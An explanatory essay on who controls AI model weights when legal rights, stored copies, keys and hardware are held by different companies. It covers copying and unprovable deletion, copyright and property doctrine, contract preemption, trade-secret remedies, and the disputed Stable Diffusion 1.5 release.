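# When legal rights to an AI model and physical custody of its weights are in different hands

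## Model weights, who holds them and who has claims on them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's input to produce an answer. Training sets these numbers, which are then stored in files. The company that trained the model (the developer) usually claims the rights in those files, but it often runs them in data centres that belong to another company, and sometimes it gives customers copies. An entitlement is a legally recognised claim over a model, whether from ownership, a licence, a contract or a statute. Custody is practical control of a stored copy and of the machines that can read it. Entitlement and custody can easily end up with different companies. This hardly matters until a bill goes unpaid, a customer uses the model in a way the developer objects to, or a government wants the model switched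 off.

### What is in the files

California's legislature has defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, according to the statute text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. At the start of training, the numbers are random. A program gives the model some text, checks how well it predicts what comes next, adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, a 2026 position paper on copyright, describes finished weights as static files, stored on physical media such as hard drives, that stay the same however often the model runs, unless someone retrains it. A copy therefore continues to work exactly as well as the original.

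Weights are distinct from source code and training data, though the three are easy to confuse. Source code is text that programmers write and other programmers can read. Training data is the material the model learned from. Nobody writes the weights, and a person who opens the file sees only numbers. According to PBS, Meta's February 2023 release of its LLaMA model included the weights and the inference code, which is the set of instructions that run the model. The release did not include the training data.

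A release from a university in Abu Dhabi shows how model weights compare in size with training data, because its makers published nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) lists 758 gigabytes of final weights for the largest of six models. The training data for the family is 21.6 terabytes, about 28 times as much, and the code fills 17 repositories. Most developers who publish weights release much less. In a comparison by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open source, an "open weights" release includes the final weights, while the developer keeps the training code and the dataset.

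The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bytes each one takes up. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its file is 758 gigabytes. Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026) measured the official files of several larger Chinese models in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*. GLM-5.3 has about twice as many parameters as K2-Horizon, 753 billion, but its file is almost the same size, 756 gigabytes, because each parameter takes up about one byte. Kimi K3, one of the largest models that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters at a little over half a byte each. Its file is about 1,560 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

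### What a model needs in order to run

The weights on the drive can't be run without inference code that matches the model's design, and supplying that code can take real work. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes the work of getting Kimi K3 to run in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. K3's design broke most of the assumptions built into such software. The engineers rebuilt the memory management and wrote the image-handling part from scratch, with Nvidia and K3's developer, Moonshot AI. Their first working version produced 44 tokens (word fragments) a second for a single user, and fifteen rounds of optimisation raised that to about 113. A company holding the weights of an unfamiliar model could presumably do the same work without the developer's help, but it would take longer and start with a worse product.

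Large models run on accelerators, specialised chips that Nvidia and a few other firms make. Yuan and colleagues calculated that Kimi K3's weights, spread evenly over 32 accelerators, take up 48.75 gigabytes of memory on each one. The system needs more memory for intermediate results and for the text of every conversation in progress. The chips also need electricity and cooling, and whoever controls the building can cut off both.

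Engineers also need login credentials to operate the machines, and customers need them to use the service. If the developer has encrypted the files, someone must also hold the decryption keys, because the files are unusable without them. Encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that weights sit in accelerator memory in readable form, even on machines with special hardware protection, because the chips must read them for every answer.

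### Copying a model, and giving it back

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy them in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Copying leaves the original unchanged and produces a second complete model.

Ten gigabits a second is not fast for a data centre. Yuan and colleagues assume 400-gigabit links between servers in their simulations, which at full speed would carry the same terabyte in 20 seconds. Real transfers are slower than the nominal rate, but even at 1 gigabit a second, a tenth of the 10-gigabit rate, the transfer would take only about two and a quarter hours.

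Extra copies of the weights also arise in ordinary business, without anyone acting in bad faith. During training, as Jain and colleagues describe it, the weights keep changing and stay within a few closely managed clusters. Once a model goes into service, the developer copies a fixed version onto rented machines in many places, where it stays loaded for long periods.

Returning weights is unlike returning a car, because a company can send back the file and still have it. The developer receives a copy of something it probably already had, and the delivery is no evidence of what remains on the sender's disks. The lawyer Evan Brown describes a related problem for customers in *The enterprise AI legal issue you probably are not thinking about yet* (2026), where an AI vendor returns all of a client's data but keeps what its system learned about the client.

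The sender cannot prove that it deleted every other copy of the weights, because they are ordinary digital data. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) observes that anyone can copy classical data, encrypted or not, so nobody can prove its deletion by classical means. *Proving Erasure* (2019) adds that copying leaves no trace. A company that first copied the file to a disk in another room could therefore pass any test the developer set, since everything the test examines would look the same as it would at an honest company. Having sent only encrypted files gives limited protection. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the key may later leak, or someone may break the cipher, which would make a retained copy readable.

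Deletion can be proved in some settings, but not for model weights held in a data centre. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions proofs of erasure that work when the device's memory has a known limit. Roughly, the verifier makes the device fill its whole memory with fresh data, which leaves no room for the old. An outsider can't verify such a limit for a data centre. The paper's quantum schemes do allow proof of deletion, but only for data that the owner encoded in quantum states to begin with, and nobody stores model weights that way. Audits, logs and sworn statements can still give the developer reason to believe that the weights were deleted, and perhaps grounds for a lawsuit if they weren't, but they don't prove deletion.

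### Powers that ownership usually bundles

A car's owner normally has legal title to it, may drive it, keeps it in the garage, has the key and needs nobody else's machinery to run it. With an AI model, different companies can hold the legal title, the right to use the model, the stored weights, the keys that give access to them and the hardware needed to run them.

| Power | What the holder can do | What the holder may still lack |
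|---|---|---|
| Legal title | License the model, sell the claim, sue | A running copy |
| Permission to use | Run or query the model lawfully, within the terms | Any means of keeping the service on |
| Possession of a copy | Store the weights and duplicate them | Keys, machines, permission |
| Possession of the keys | Make an encrypted copy readable, or refuse to | A copy to decrypt |
| Control of the machines | Start and stop whatever runs on them | Permission, and perhaps the keys |
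| Ability to supply the next version | Improve or repair the model, or decline to | Any hold over copies already out |

Even the top row is uncertain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no settled precedent exists on copyright in weights, and that such copyright is rather unlikely because the law requires a human author.

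Some users already consider legal rights to a model separately from control of the machines that run it when they choose a model. *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026), a paper on AI for mining, sets out a "control criterion" with several tests. One requires the weights to be under a permissive licence. Another requires the machines to be in the European Union, under the operator's own control, and free of any dependence on providers that a foreign government could compel to disclose data. A permissively licensed model fails the criterion if it runs on machines that don't meet these conditions.

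Control of the machines can also be split. Jain and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer rents a virtual machine and controls the software inside it, while the cloud company controls the underlying hardware. Either can stop the model, but only the cloud company has physical access to the hardware.

A developer that loses track of a copy keeps only one power, the ability to supply the next version, which has no close counterpart with cars. According to LMSYS, Kimi K3 is nearly three times the size of its predecessor, K2.5, and differs from it in several basic parts of its design. Someone with the K2.5 weights can run K2.5 indefinitely and train it further, but cannot turn it into K3. This limitation matters more the faster the field moves, and at present old models lose value quickly.

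### Halting and redeploying

Halting a model means stopping it from being run, on one system or on all of them. Redeploying it means putting a halted or withdrawn model back into use, or running it on different machines. California's statutory definition of "deploy" is broader than ordinary usage. Under the text at Counsel Stack, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore deploy a model by handing over the files, without running it.

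Whoever controls the machines can easily halt one copy of a model by ending the program or cutting the power. The weight files normally survive, so the same people can start the model again.

Halting all copies requires reaching every machine that holds the weights, including any that nobody disclosed, and because deletion cannot be proven, no one can be certain of having finished. Redeployment requires only one surviving copy and the code, chips and keys to run it. If ten companies are running a model and nine obey an order to stop, the model is still running. Halting every copy may be feasible if the weights have never left a few data centres that the developer monitors, but it is hopeless for *K2-Horizon*, which anyone can download under a licence that permits reuse.

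### A developer, a host and a licensee

Suppose a developer, D, trains a model and claims the rights in it. A host, H, stores the weights in its data centre and runs them for D. A licensee, L, has a contract with D to use the model. L may log in to H's machines to use it or may have its own copy. Real developers often have several hosts. Anthropic, for example, spreads its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*.

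If D stops paying H, H can suspend the service even though D holds title to the model. L then loses access too, though L has paid its own bills. H still has a valuable file on its disks, but no permission to use it for its own ends. If D kept another copy, the file gives H little leverage, but D still has to replace the computing capacity. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic's agreement for capacity in two SpaceX data-centre clusters costs $1.25 billion a month, and that either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice. Ninety days is ample time to move a terabyte of weights, but finding that much computing capacity elsewhere is much harder.

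Suppose L uses the model for something that D believes the contract forbids, and L disagrees. If L works through a login that D controls, D can revoke it immediately, and L must argue its case without the model. If L has a readable copy on its own machines, L can keep using the model while D argues. Even when the contract is identical, custody of the weights determines who has to go to court to change anything and who is harmed by the delay.

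Insolvency can involve people who signed none of these contracts. An expert interviewed for Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (2026), which covers companies that rent out AI computing, expects a failed host's assets to remain, perhaps under a new owner and at new prices. If H fails, whoever takes over its buildings and chips would then have custody of D's weights. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (2026) makes a similar point, that the continuity of AI services in general may come to depend on lenders, investors and operators outside the service contract. If D fails instead, L's own copy still works, but a login is useless unless somebody pays H. D's claims pass to whoever buys them, and there may be no next version of the model.

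Several kinds of evidence help show how such disputes end. Legal doctrine and court orders indicate what D can claim and whom a judge can bind. Contracts record what companies promised each other beforehand. Two 2026 disputes, over Claude on classified Pentagon networks and over the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline, show what people did under pressure. Technical work on locking weights helps show whether engineers can tie custody of the weights to permission.

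## What the law recognises as owned in a weights file

When a host refuses to return a model, the developer will claim to own the file. Whether a court would agree matters most when the developer has no contract with whoever holds the file, such as the buyer of a bankrupt host's data centre or a stranger who downloaded a copy. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, explains in *Digital assets as personal property* (2024) that in principle everyone has to respect a property right, while a contract binds only those who took on the duty. Copyright, the European Union's database right and the old rules about possessing goods could each give a developer something like property in weights. Trade-secret law can also help while the weights stay secret.

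### Copyright and the missing author

Under US law, a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that weights have one. They start from the US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance on AI-generated text and images, which requires a human to have had creative control over the work and to have formed its expressive elements. Typing a prompt is often not enough. The Office compares it to instructing a commissioned artist, who decides how the picture looks even though the customer says what it should show.

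Henderson and Lemley see training as similar. Engineers choose the data and the method, but they don't pick the numbers that result. Researchers who want a model to have a particular political outlook still work indirectly, by collecting texts that share the outlook and training the model until its answers lean that way. Engineers can now edit some specific behaviours directly, but training still produces most of what a model does.

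The other objection to copyright in weights would hold even if a court found that they had a human author. US copyright does not cover a procedure, process, system or method of operation, however it is written down. Weights determine which arithmetic a computer performs on an input, so they probably fall under this exclusion.

Ordinary software is functional too, yet copyright protects it. Object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, is unreadable to most people, but copying it infringes copyright, as US courts have accepted since the 1980s. Someone who takes a weights file takes all of it, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer wrote the source code from which a compiler produced the object code, and nobody wrote anything comparable for the weights. A developer might point to its training code, data and settings, but these determine much less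 of the result than source code does, because they give different weights when the random starting numbers change.

*Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on European law, suggests that high-level human control of the training run may be enough for authorship, although the outcome is often unpredictable and hard to interpret even for the people in charge. The post treats function as the harder obstacle to copyright. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an element is not original if its technical function dictates its form, and a weight can only take the form of its numerical value.

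Developers could also base a copyright claim on their choice of training data. Copyright can protect a creative selection of other people's material, but the US Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that a telephone directory was not creative enough. Henderson and Lemley think that taking whatever is available on the internet and filtering it automatically probably fails too. Even if a court protected a carefully chosen dataset, the developer would still have to show that the weights are substantially similar to it, which would be difficult because a file of numbers rarely resembles a collection of works.

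More strangely, a developer could train the model to memorise text the developer owns, then claim that every copy of the weights contains that text. No developer is likely to try this in court, because authors and publishers who sue AI companies already argue that weights contain copies of their works, and the companies deny it.

The inference code that runs the model is a better candidate for copyright than the weights, because people wrote it. But someone who has the weights can run them with different code. Henderson and Lemley described inference code in 2024 as fairly simple and easy to swap. That is less true now, because new model designs can require more engineering work, but a competent rival can still write its own version without copying the original.

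Developments since then have concerned AI outputs more than weights. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington affirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The applicant in that case had named a machine as the author of a picture. The ruling strengthens the first step of the argument against copyright in weights, but leaves open how much human control over a training run would count as authorship.

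### The European database right

EU law gives database makers a separate right that requires no author or creativity. A company qualifies if it made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. The United States has no equivalent right.

The first difficulty is that a weights file may not meet the definition of a database, which requires independent items that are arranged systematically or methodically and that people can access individually. In the *OPAP* case, the Court of Justice explained that items are independent if they can be separated without affecting their value. A search function can find any number in a weights file, but that number, say 0.0173, is useless without the rest of the model.

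The Wolters Kluwer post nevertheless argues that weights could qualify. It relies on the later *Verlag Esterbauer* case, in which the court accepted that a topographical map can be a database and said that an extracted item's value depends on its worth to anyone interested in it, not only to a typical user. That reasoning suits a map, since a cyclist can use the location of one path, but it is harder to think of anyone who wants one weight. Somebody might want a whole layer, but mostly to use it with other layers.

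The investment test is worse for developers, even though frontier training runs are very expensive. *BHB v William Hill* held that the investment must go into finding and collecting existing materials, not creating them. Training creates the weights, so its cost would not count. The post suggests two ways round this. One is that the weights represent information that was already in the training data. The other is that the weights, being numbers, already existed and training merely collected them. The second argument goes too far, because it would mean that nobody ever creates a number. The first is more plausible, particularly if a court treats training as an investment in presenting the data in a structured form.

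If a developer won on both points, it would get a right that lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment could start a new term. The developer could enforce the right against anyone who extracted or reused a substantial part of the file, including someone who fine-tuned the model and passed it on. But only individuals and companies based in the EU can hold the right, which excludes most of the developers whose models are involved in current disputes.

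### Whether anyone can possess a file

English law traditionally divided personal property into physical objects, which people can possess, and rights such as debts, which they can only enforce by suing. Liens and claims for conversion both depend on possession. A lien lets someone who has worked on another person's property, such as a car mechanic, keep it until the owner pays. Conversion is the civil wrong of treating someone else's goods in a way that is inconsistent with that person's rights. Liability is strict, so a person can commit conversion innocently.

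The English case closest to a hosting dispute is *Your Response v Datateam*, a 2014 Court of Appeal decision. Datateam, a magazine publisher, hired Your Response to manage its subscriber database. They fell out over fees, and Your Response withheld the database. *Tangible vs intangible*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS, sets out the general rule that a lien can cover tangible but not intangible property. The court declined to change this rule. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the judges accepted that a company can control electronic information but held that it cannot possess it. They also admitted that extending the law would have brought it closer to modern technology. Your Response therefore had no lien, and its refusal to supply a copy was a breach of contract.

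Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since 2 December 2025, something no longer falls outside property law merely because it is neither a physical object nor a right to sue. The Act leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify as property.

Weights are a poor fit for the tests that courts are likely to use. The Law Commission had cryptocurrency tokens mainly in mind. A token exists and works whether or not any law recognises it, and so does a weights file. But the Commission also looked for rivalrousness, meaning that one person's use of a thing interferes with someone else making the same use of it at the same time. Weights lack this quality, because ten companies can run the same weights at once without interfering with each other. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission considered digital files, like information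 in general, not to be rivalrous. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, reads the Commission's final report the same way, but adds that it treats rivalrousness as a guide and not a strict condition. 3PB's *Three Months On* (2026) describes one of the first rulings under the Act, in which a court accepted the cryptocurrency Tether as property partly because one person's holding excludes anyone else's.

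Even if the law clearly recognised weights as property, their owner would not have every property remedy. In the High Court's *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (2026), a man alleged that his estranged wife had secretly recorded him to learn the recovery phrase for his Bitcoin wallet, and had then moved 2,323 bitcoins, worth at least £160 million. Everyone agreed that Bitcoin is property, but Mr Justice Cotter held that the owner could not sue for conversion, because the House of Lords had confined it to physical goods in *OBG v Allan*. CMS's *Victims of cryptocurrency theft cannot pursue claims in conversion* explains that the man could continue with other claims, including unjust enrichment and breach of confidence. Bitcoin is far more like a physical object than a copyable file is, so a developer has little hope of suing in England for conversion of weights.

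Some American courts, by contrast, have allowed claims for conversion of intangible property. In *Kremen v Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court sitting in California held that a company that registered internet domain names could be liable for conversion after it transferred a name to a third party because of a forged letter, even though it had acted in good faith. New York's highest court allowed a claim for conversion of electronic data in *Thyroff v Nationwide* (2007). The English judgment discusses both cases and quotes Lord Hoffmann, from the earlier House of Lords case, on the "profligate extension of tort law" in the United States. Courts in Canada and New Zealand have been more receptive to such claims, and a New Zealand judge held in 2019 that digital files can be possessed for the purposes of conversion.

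### A host that wants to be paid first

Suppose D, the developer, has fallen behind on its bills and wants to move to another data centre. H, the host, has the only copy of D's latest model and refuses to send it until D pays.

In England, property law helps neither side much. Lewis points out in *Virtual possession* that H has no lien unless the contract gives it one. D cannot sue for conversion. A judge would therefore turn to the contract. If H promised to return the file on request, refusing is a breach, and H has to claim its money separately. If the contract lets H keep the file until D pays, H can probably keep it. A vague contract may still be enough for D. The publisher won in *Your Response*, where the contract was partly oral and partly written, according to Gowling WLG's *I want my data back*.

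The answer changes if D shipped its own drives to H. Drives are goods, so D could sue for their conversion, which would give them more legal protection than the model stored on them. H might be able to claim a lien over the drives if it had done the right kind of work on them.

In New York, D can also use *Thyroff* to argue that H is converting its data by withholding the file. D would still have to show a better right to the file than H's, and copyright would be a weak basis for one. H would presumably reply that it is only holding the file as security. *Thyroff* recognised conversion of data, not a lien over it, but H can argue that a court willing to treat the file like goods for D's claim should do the same for H's lien. Both arguments fail under traditional English law.

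The New York claim would matter most if H went bankrupt and a buyer took over the machines, because the buyer would have no contract with D. The buyer could still be liable for conversion, which requires neither a contract nor bad intent. Damages for conversion normally reflect the owner's loss, which would be much smaller if D had another copy of the model.

### What a contract can do, and to whom

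Because property rights in the weights are so doubtful, D's best claims against H usually come from H's promises. A contract can specify how many copies H may keep, whether H may hold on to them when a bill is overdue, and what H must do with them when the arrangement ends. D can enforce these promises without owning the weights.

However, D can enforce its contract terms only against people who agreed to them. If H lets another company copy the file, D can sue H, but the other company never agreed to D's terms. D might have a claim against that company if it deliberately procured the breach. A claim against someone who found the file online and knew nothing about H would be much harder.

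People often re-upload publicly released weights with the licence altered or missing, as Henderson and Lemley note, and the next person to download them may never see the original terms. Open-source licences normally deal with this through copyright, because anyone who copies the work without meeting the licence's conditions is an infringer, whether or not they agreed to them. If nobody has copyright in the weights, copying them is not copyright infringement, and the licence binds at most those who accepted it as a contract.

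US copyright law can also defeat a contract claim between two companies that did sign a contract. The Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress left that material free to copy and a private contract could otherwise take that freedom away. Tort claims, such as conversion, may also be preempted.

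Courts disagree about when copyright law preempts a contract claim. In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract differs from copyright because it requires an agreement, so preemption would almost never apply to a contract. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in *Genius v Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, did not own the lyrics, but its terms forbade copying the transcriptions. The court rejected its contract claim against Google, holding that it was in substance a claim to control copying. Although New York law is fairly favourable to a developer that wants its file back, the federal appeals court there is unusually strict with one that sues under a contract to prevent copying.

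A California trial judge went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), which concerned a company that collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. He held that enforcing X's terms would frustrate the purposes of copyright law, because X was trying to exclude people from posts it did not own. Henderson and Lemley expect the three approaches to affect model licences roughly as follows.

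| Term in the licence | Under *ProCD* | Under *Genius* | Under *Bright Data* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | More likely to survive | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| No commercial use | Almost certainly survives | Fails if the forbidden use is copying | At risk |
| No harmful uses, such as impersonation | Likely to survive | May survive, since it targets more than copying | At risk, but policy reasons may save it |

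A negotiated hosting contract should be more likely to survive copyright preemption than these public licences. The *Bright Data* judge distinguished X's terms, which hundreds of millions of users could only accept or decline, from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. Promises to pay usually survive preemption even in the stricter courts. H's duty to return the file is also fairly unlike any right under copyright, although a ban on H making further copies is closer to one.

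All of these predictions are based on cases about lyrics, social media posts and telephone directories. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over its model terms. They also think that many of those terms should fail, so their predictions match their preferences. The lack of lawsuits is only weak evidence that they are right, because developers have another reason not to sue. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, and if a developer persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly, the ruling would help the websites' owners sue that developer.

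## Trade-secret remedies and the record of leaked models

Model weights can be a trade secret even if no court would treat them as property. To win a trade-secret case, a developer must show that the weights are valuable because they are secret and that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. It does not have to show that a human wrote them or that anyone can possess them. American companies usually sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, whose civil remedies are in section 1836 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. EU countries have their own laws, which implement the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/943).

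### What a developer has to prove

*Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, explains that a plaintiff must show that it has a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Weights are secret if competitors don't generally know them and can't easily get them by proper means. This is easy to show for a closed model, because customers receive its answers but never see its weights. A rival may train its own model on those answers, but that produces different weights. Published weights, such as those of *K2-Horizon*, are not secret.

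The weights must also be worth something because they are secret. A new frontier model meets this requirement, but an old one may not, since a competitor gains little by stealing a model worse than one it can download for free.

Reasonable protective measures don't have to be perfect. A developer can give copies to hosts and licensees without losing trade-secret protection if their contracts require confidentiality. Encryption, restricted logins and access logs strengthen the developer's case. Its case is weaker if it sends the files to almost anyone who fills in a form.

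Under US law, misappropriation includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. It also includes disclosing or using a secret without consent, if the person got it improperly or had a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. An engineer at a data centre who copies a customer's weights onto a personal drive is a clear case of misappropriation.

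The engineer's next employer is harder to sue. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed an amended version and did not allow another. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This defence would be much weaker for a company that knowingly ran another developer's weights, because a weights file is hard to mistake for an engineer's general experience.

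### Hosts and licensees with lawful copies

Suppose again that a host, H, refuses to return a developer D's weights because of an unpaid bill. H received the file with D's consent, so misappropriation is hard to show unless H runs the model for its own purposes or shows the file to someone else. Trade-secret law gives D no general right to get the file back, so D has to rely on its contract. If H starts selling access to the model to recover the debt, it is using the model without consent, and D has a good claim. The EU directive is a little stricter, because unauthorised copying of a file can itself be unlawful acquisition, so even making an extra backup might be unlawful.

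L, the licensee, is difficult to pursue for other reasons. D willingly gave L a copy, and L now uses it for something that D believes the licence forbids. Both the US definitions and the directive cover a person who breaks a duty to limit use, but L, unlike a thief, can argue that the owner agreed, because it has a signed licence that permits many uses. A judge would have to decide what the licence allows before deciding whether L misappropriated anything. If the clause is ambiguous, D will struggle to show that it is likely to win at trial, which American courts normally require before they grant an early injunction.

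L may also have kept the weights confidential, in which case the secret is worth as much as before and D's real objection is to what L does with the model. Unlike a thief who is about to publish the file, L can argue that money would compensate D for any excess use, because D once accepted a price for L's use.

### Remedies in American courts

The most important remedy is an injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes before the other side has had a full hearing, and can replace it with a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial. Congress barred judges from using these orders to stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. An injunction could be very effective against an established company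 that is running stolen weights, because such a company has a lot to lose from contempt of court. However, D needs an order that reaches every company with a copy.

A court can also order people to take steps to protect a secret. For weights, these might include encrypting a copy, moving it to a machine with no internet connection, listing everyone who received it, or letting a neutral examiner search the disks. An exact copy of a weights file is easier to search for than know-how because it takes up hundreds of gigabytes and has the same digital fingerprint as the original. But encrypting the file or converting it to another format changes the fingerprint, and an examiner can search only the disks that someone discloses or discovers.

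Deleting the copy early may not be allowed, because the copy is evidence. In April 2026 a federal judge in California barred a company that labels data for AI developers from using, disclosing or destroying information allegedly taken from a competitor, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). A similar order about weights would preserve the file until the case ended, though a judge could have an outside examiner hold it.

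In exceptional circumstances that make an injunction unfair, a court can let the defendant keep using the secret in return for a reasonable royalty, but for no longer than the court could have banned the use. A hospital might be a good candidate if it innocently bought a product containing stolen weights and then built its record-keeping around it. The hospital would pay D and keep using the model.

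Damages cover the plaintiff's actual loss and any further gain the defendant made, or else a reasonable royalty. For wilful and malicious misappropriation, a court can add up to twice that amount, so a loss of $10 million could cost the defendant $30 million, plus legal fees. This might deter a large company, but an individual who leaks a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train will rarely be able to pay the damages.

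The most drastic remedy is civil seizure, in which federal officers take property without warning its holder. Section 1836 reserves it for extraordinary circumstances. The applicant must show, among other things, that:

- the target would evade or ignore an ordinary injunction;
- the target would destroy, move or hide the material if warned;
- the target probably obtained the secret by improper means, or conspired to;
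- the target actually possesses the secret and the property that officers would seize.

The court then keeps the seized material, offline unless both sides agree otherwise, and holds a hearing within seven days. The applicant must put up security and may have to pay damages if the seizure was wrongful. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes such sanctions as a counterbalance to the new seizure power.

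The last two conditions in the list matter most for weights. If L only exceeded a limit on use, it probably hasn't used improper means, so D couldn't have L's machines seized. The requirement of actual possession protects hosts. The Senate Judiciary Committee said in its 2016 report on the bill that a company whose servers merely store someone else's stolen secret would not be subject to seizure. Federal officers could therefore take a thief's portable drive, but probably not the rented cloud machines where the thief runs the model.

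Judges have granted few of these seizure orders. In one of the first, *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), a former employee had not responded to an earlier order, and a New York judge authorised the seizure of client contact lists the employee held, which were small enough to email, unlike most model weights.

### Remedies under the EU directive

European courts can also order defendants to stop using or disclosing a secret, before trial under Article 10 and after it under Article 12. Before trial, they can order the seizure or handover of products suspected of benefiting from the secret. A judge may instead let a defendant who deposits a guarantee keep using the secret, but may not allow disclosure in exchange for a guarantee, presumably because disclosure can't be reversed. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that Article 11 adds safeguards, including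 proportionality and a way to revoke interim orders.

After a final decision, Article 12 allows a court to order the defendant to destroy electronic files containing the secret or deliver them to the winning claimant. This remedy suits model weights unusually well, although the court would still rely on the defendant to be honest about how many copies exist. A court can also order the infringer to recall goods that benefit significantly from the secret, which would plausibly include a factory robot running a stolen model. An online chatbot is harder to recall, but an order to stop using the weights would cover it.

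Article 13 lets some defendants pay compensation instead of stopping their use of the secret. The defendant must at first have had no reason to know that its supplier was acting unlawfully, stopping must cause the defendant disproportionate harm, and money must seem reasonably satisfactory to the secret's holder. The payment cannot exceed the royalties that would have been due for the period in which the court could have banned the use. Unlike the American royalty, this option is unavailable to anyone who knew from the start that the weights were stolen. Article 14 provides for damages from people who knew or should have known that they were acting unlawfully, and allows member states to limit the liability of employees who acted without intent.

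### When the file is public

People who download a file through a torrent also upload pieces of it to others, so the developer of a leaked model has no central server to shut down. Strangers who download the weights once they are widely available can also argue in court that the weights are no longer secret.

In 1999 programmers posted code online that could break the encryption on DVDs, and the industry body that licensed the encryption sued people who republished the code. A California court granted a preliminary injunction in January 2000. An appeals court reversed it four years later, in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. The court added that a brief or obscure posting need not destroy a secret. A developer that finds its weights on a little-known site within an hour of their posting may therefore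 still have a trade secret. In the EU, Article 13 of the Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to lift a ban at the defendant's request if the information has stopped being secret for reasons not attributable to the defendant.

The person who leaked the weights remains liable. The table below gives the likely effect of each remedy in three situations, assuming the developer has a good claim.

| Remedy | One known copy | Several known copies | Public torrent |
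|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Stops use if the holder obeys | Must reach every holder, since one that refuses can keep the model running | May bind the leaker, but probably not strangers |
| Compelled protective acts | Can isolate the copy | Can also help trace the others | May identify the leaker |
| US royalty instead of an injunction | Developer gets paid while use continues | May suit some holders and not others | Anonymous users won't pay |
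| Damages | Compensate, if the holder has money | Compensate, and may deter companies | Leaker probably can't pay |
| US civil seizure | Works best on a thief's own drive | The first seizure may warn other holders | Useless |
| EU destruction and recall | Removes the copies the holder admits to | Removes the defendants' files and products | Misses unknown downloaders |
| EU compensation instead | Lets an innocent user continue | Same, for each innocent user | Little use |

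### Three disputed or leaked models

On 20 October 2022 Runway, an American company that makes video software, published version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power used to train the model, asked Hugging Face to remove it. Hugging Face wrote on the model's page that Stability had called the release "a leak of their IP". It added that it did not know what the two companies had agreed, and marked the model as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request.

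Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied on the same page that there had been no breach. He credited the model to researchers at Runway and LMU Munich, a German university, and thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability withdrew the request within about a day. A trade-secret claim would have had poor prospects, because Stability would have needed to show that the weights were its secret and that Runway, which had helped create them, owed it a duty not to publish. In August 2024 Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page. Other users uploaded it again, and it is still easy to find.

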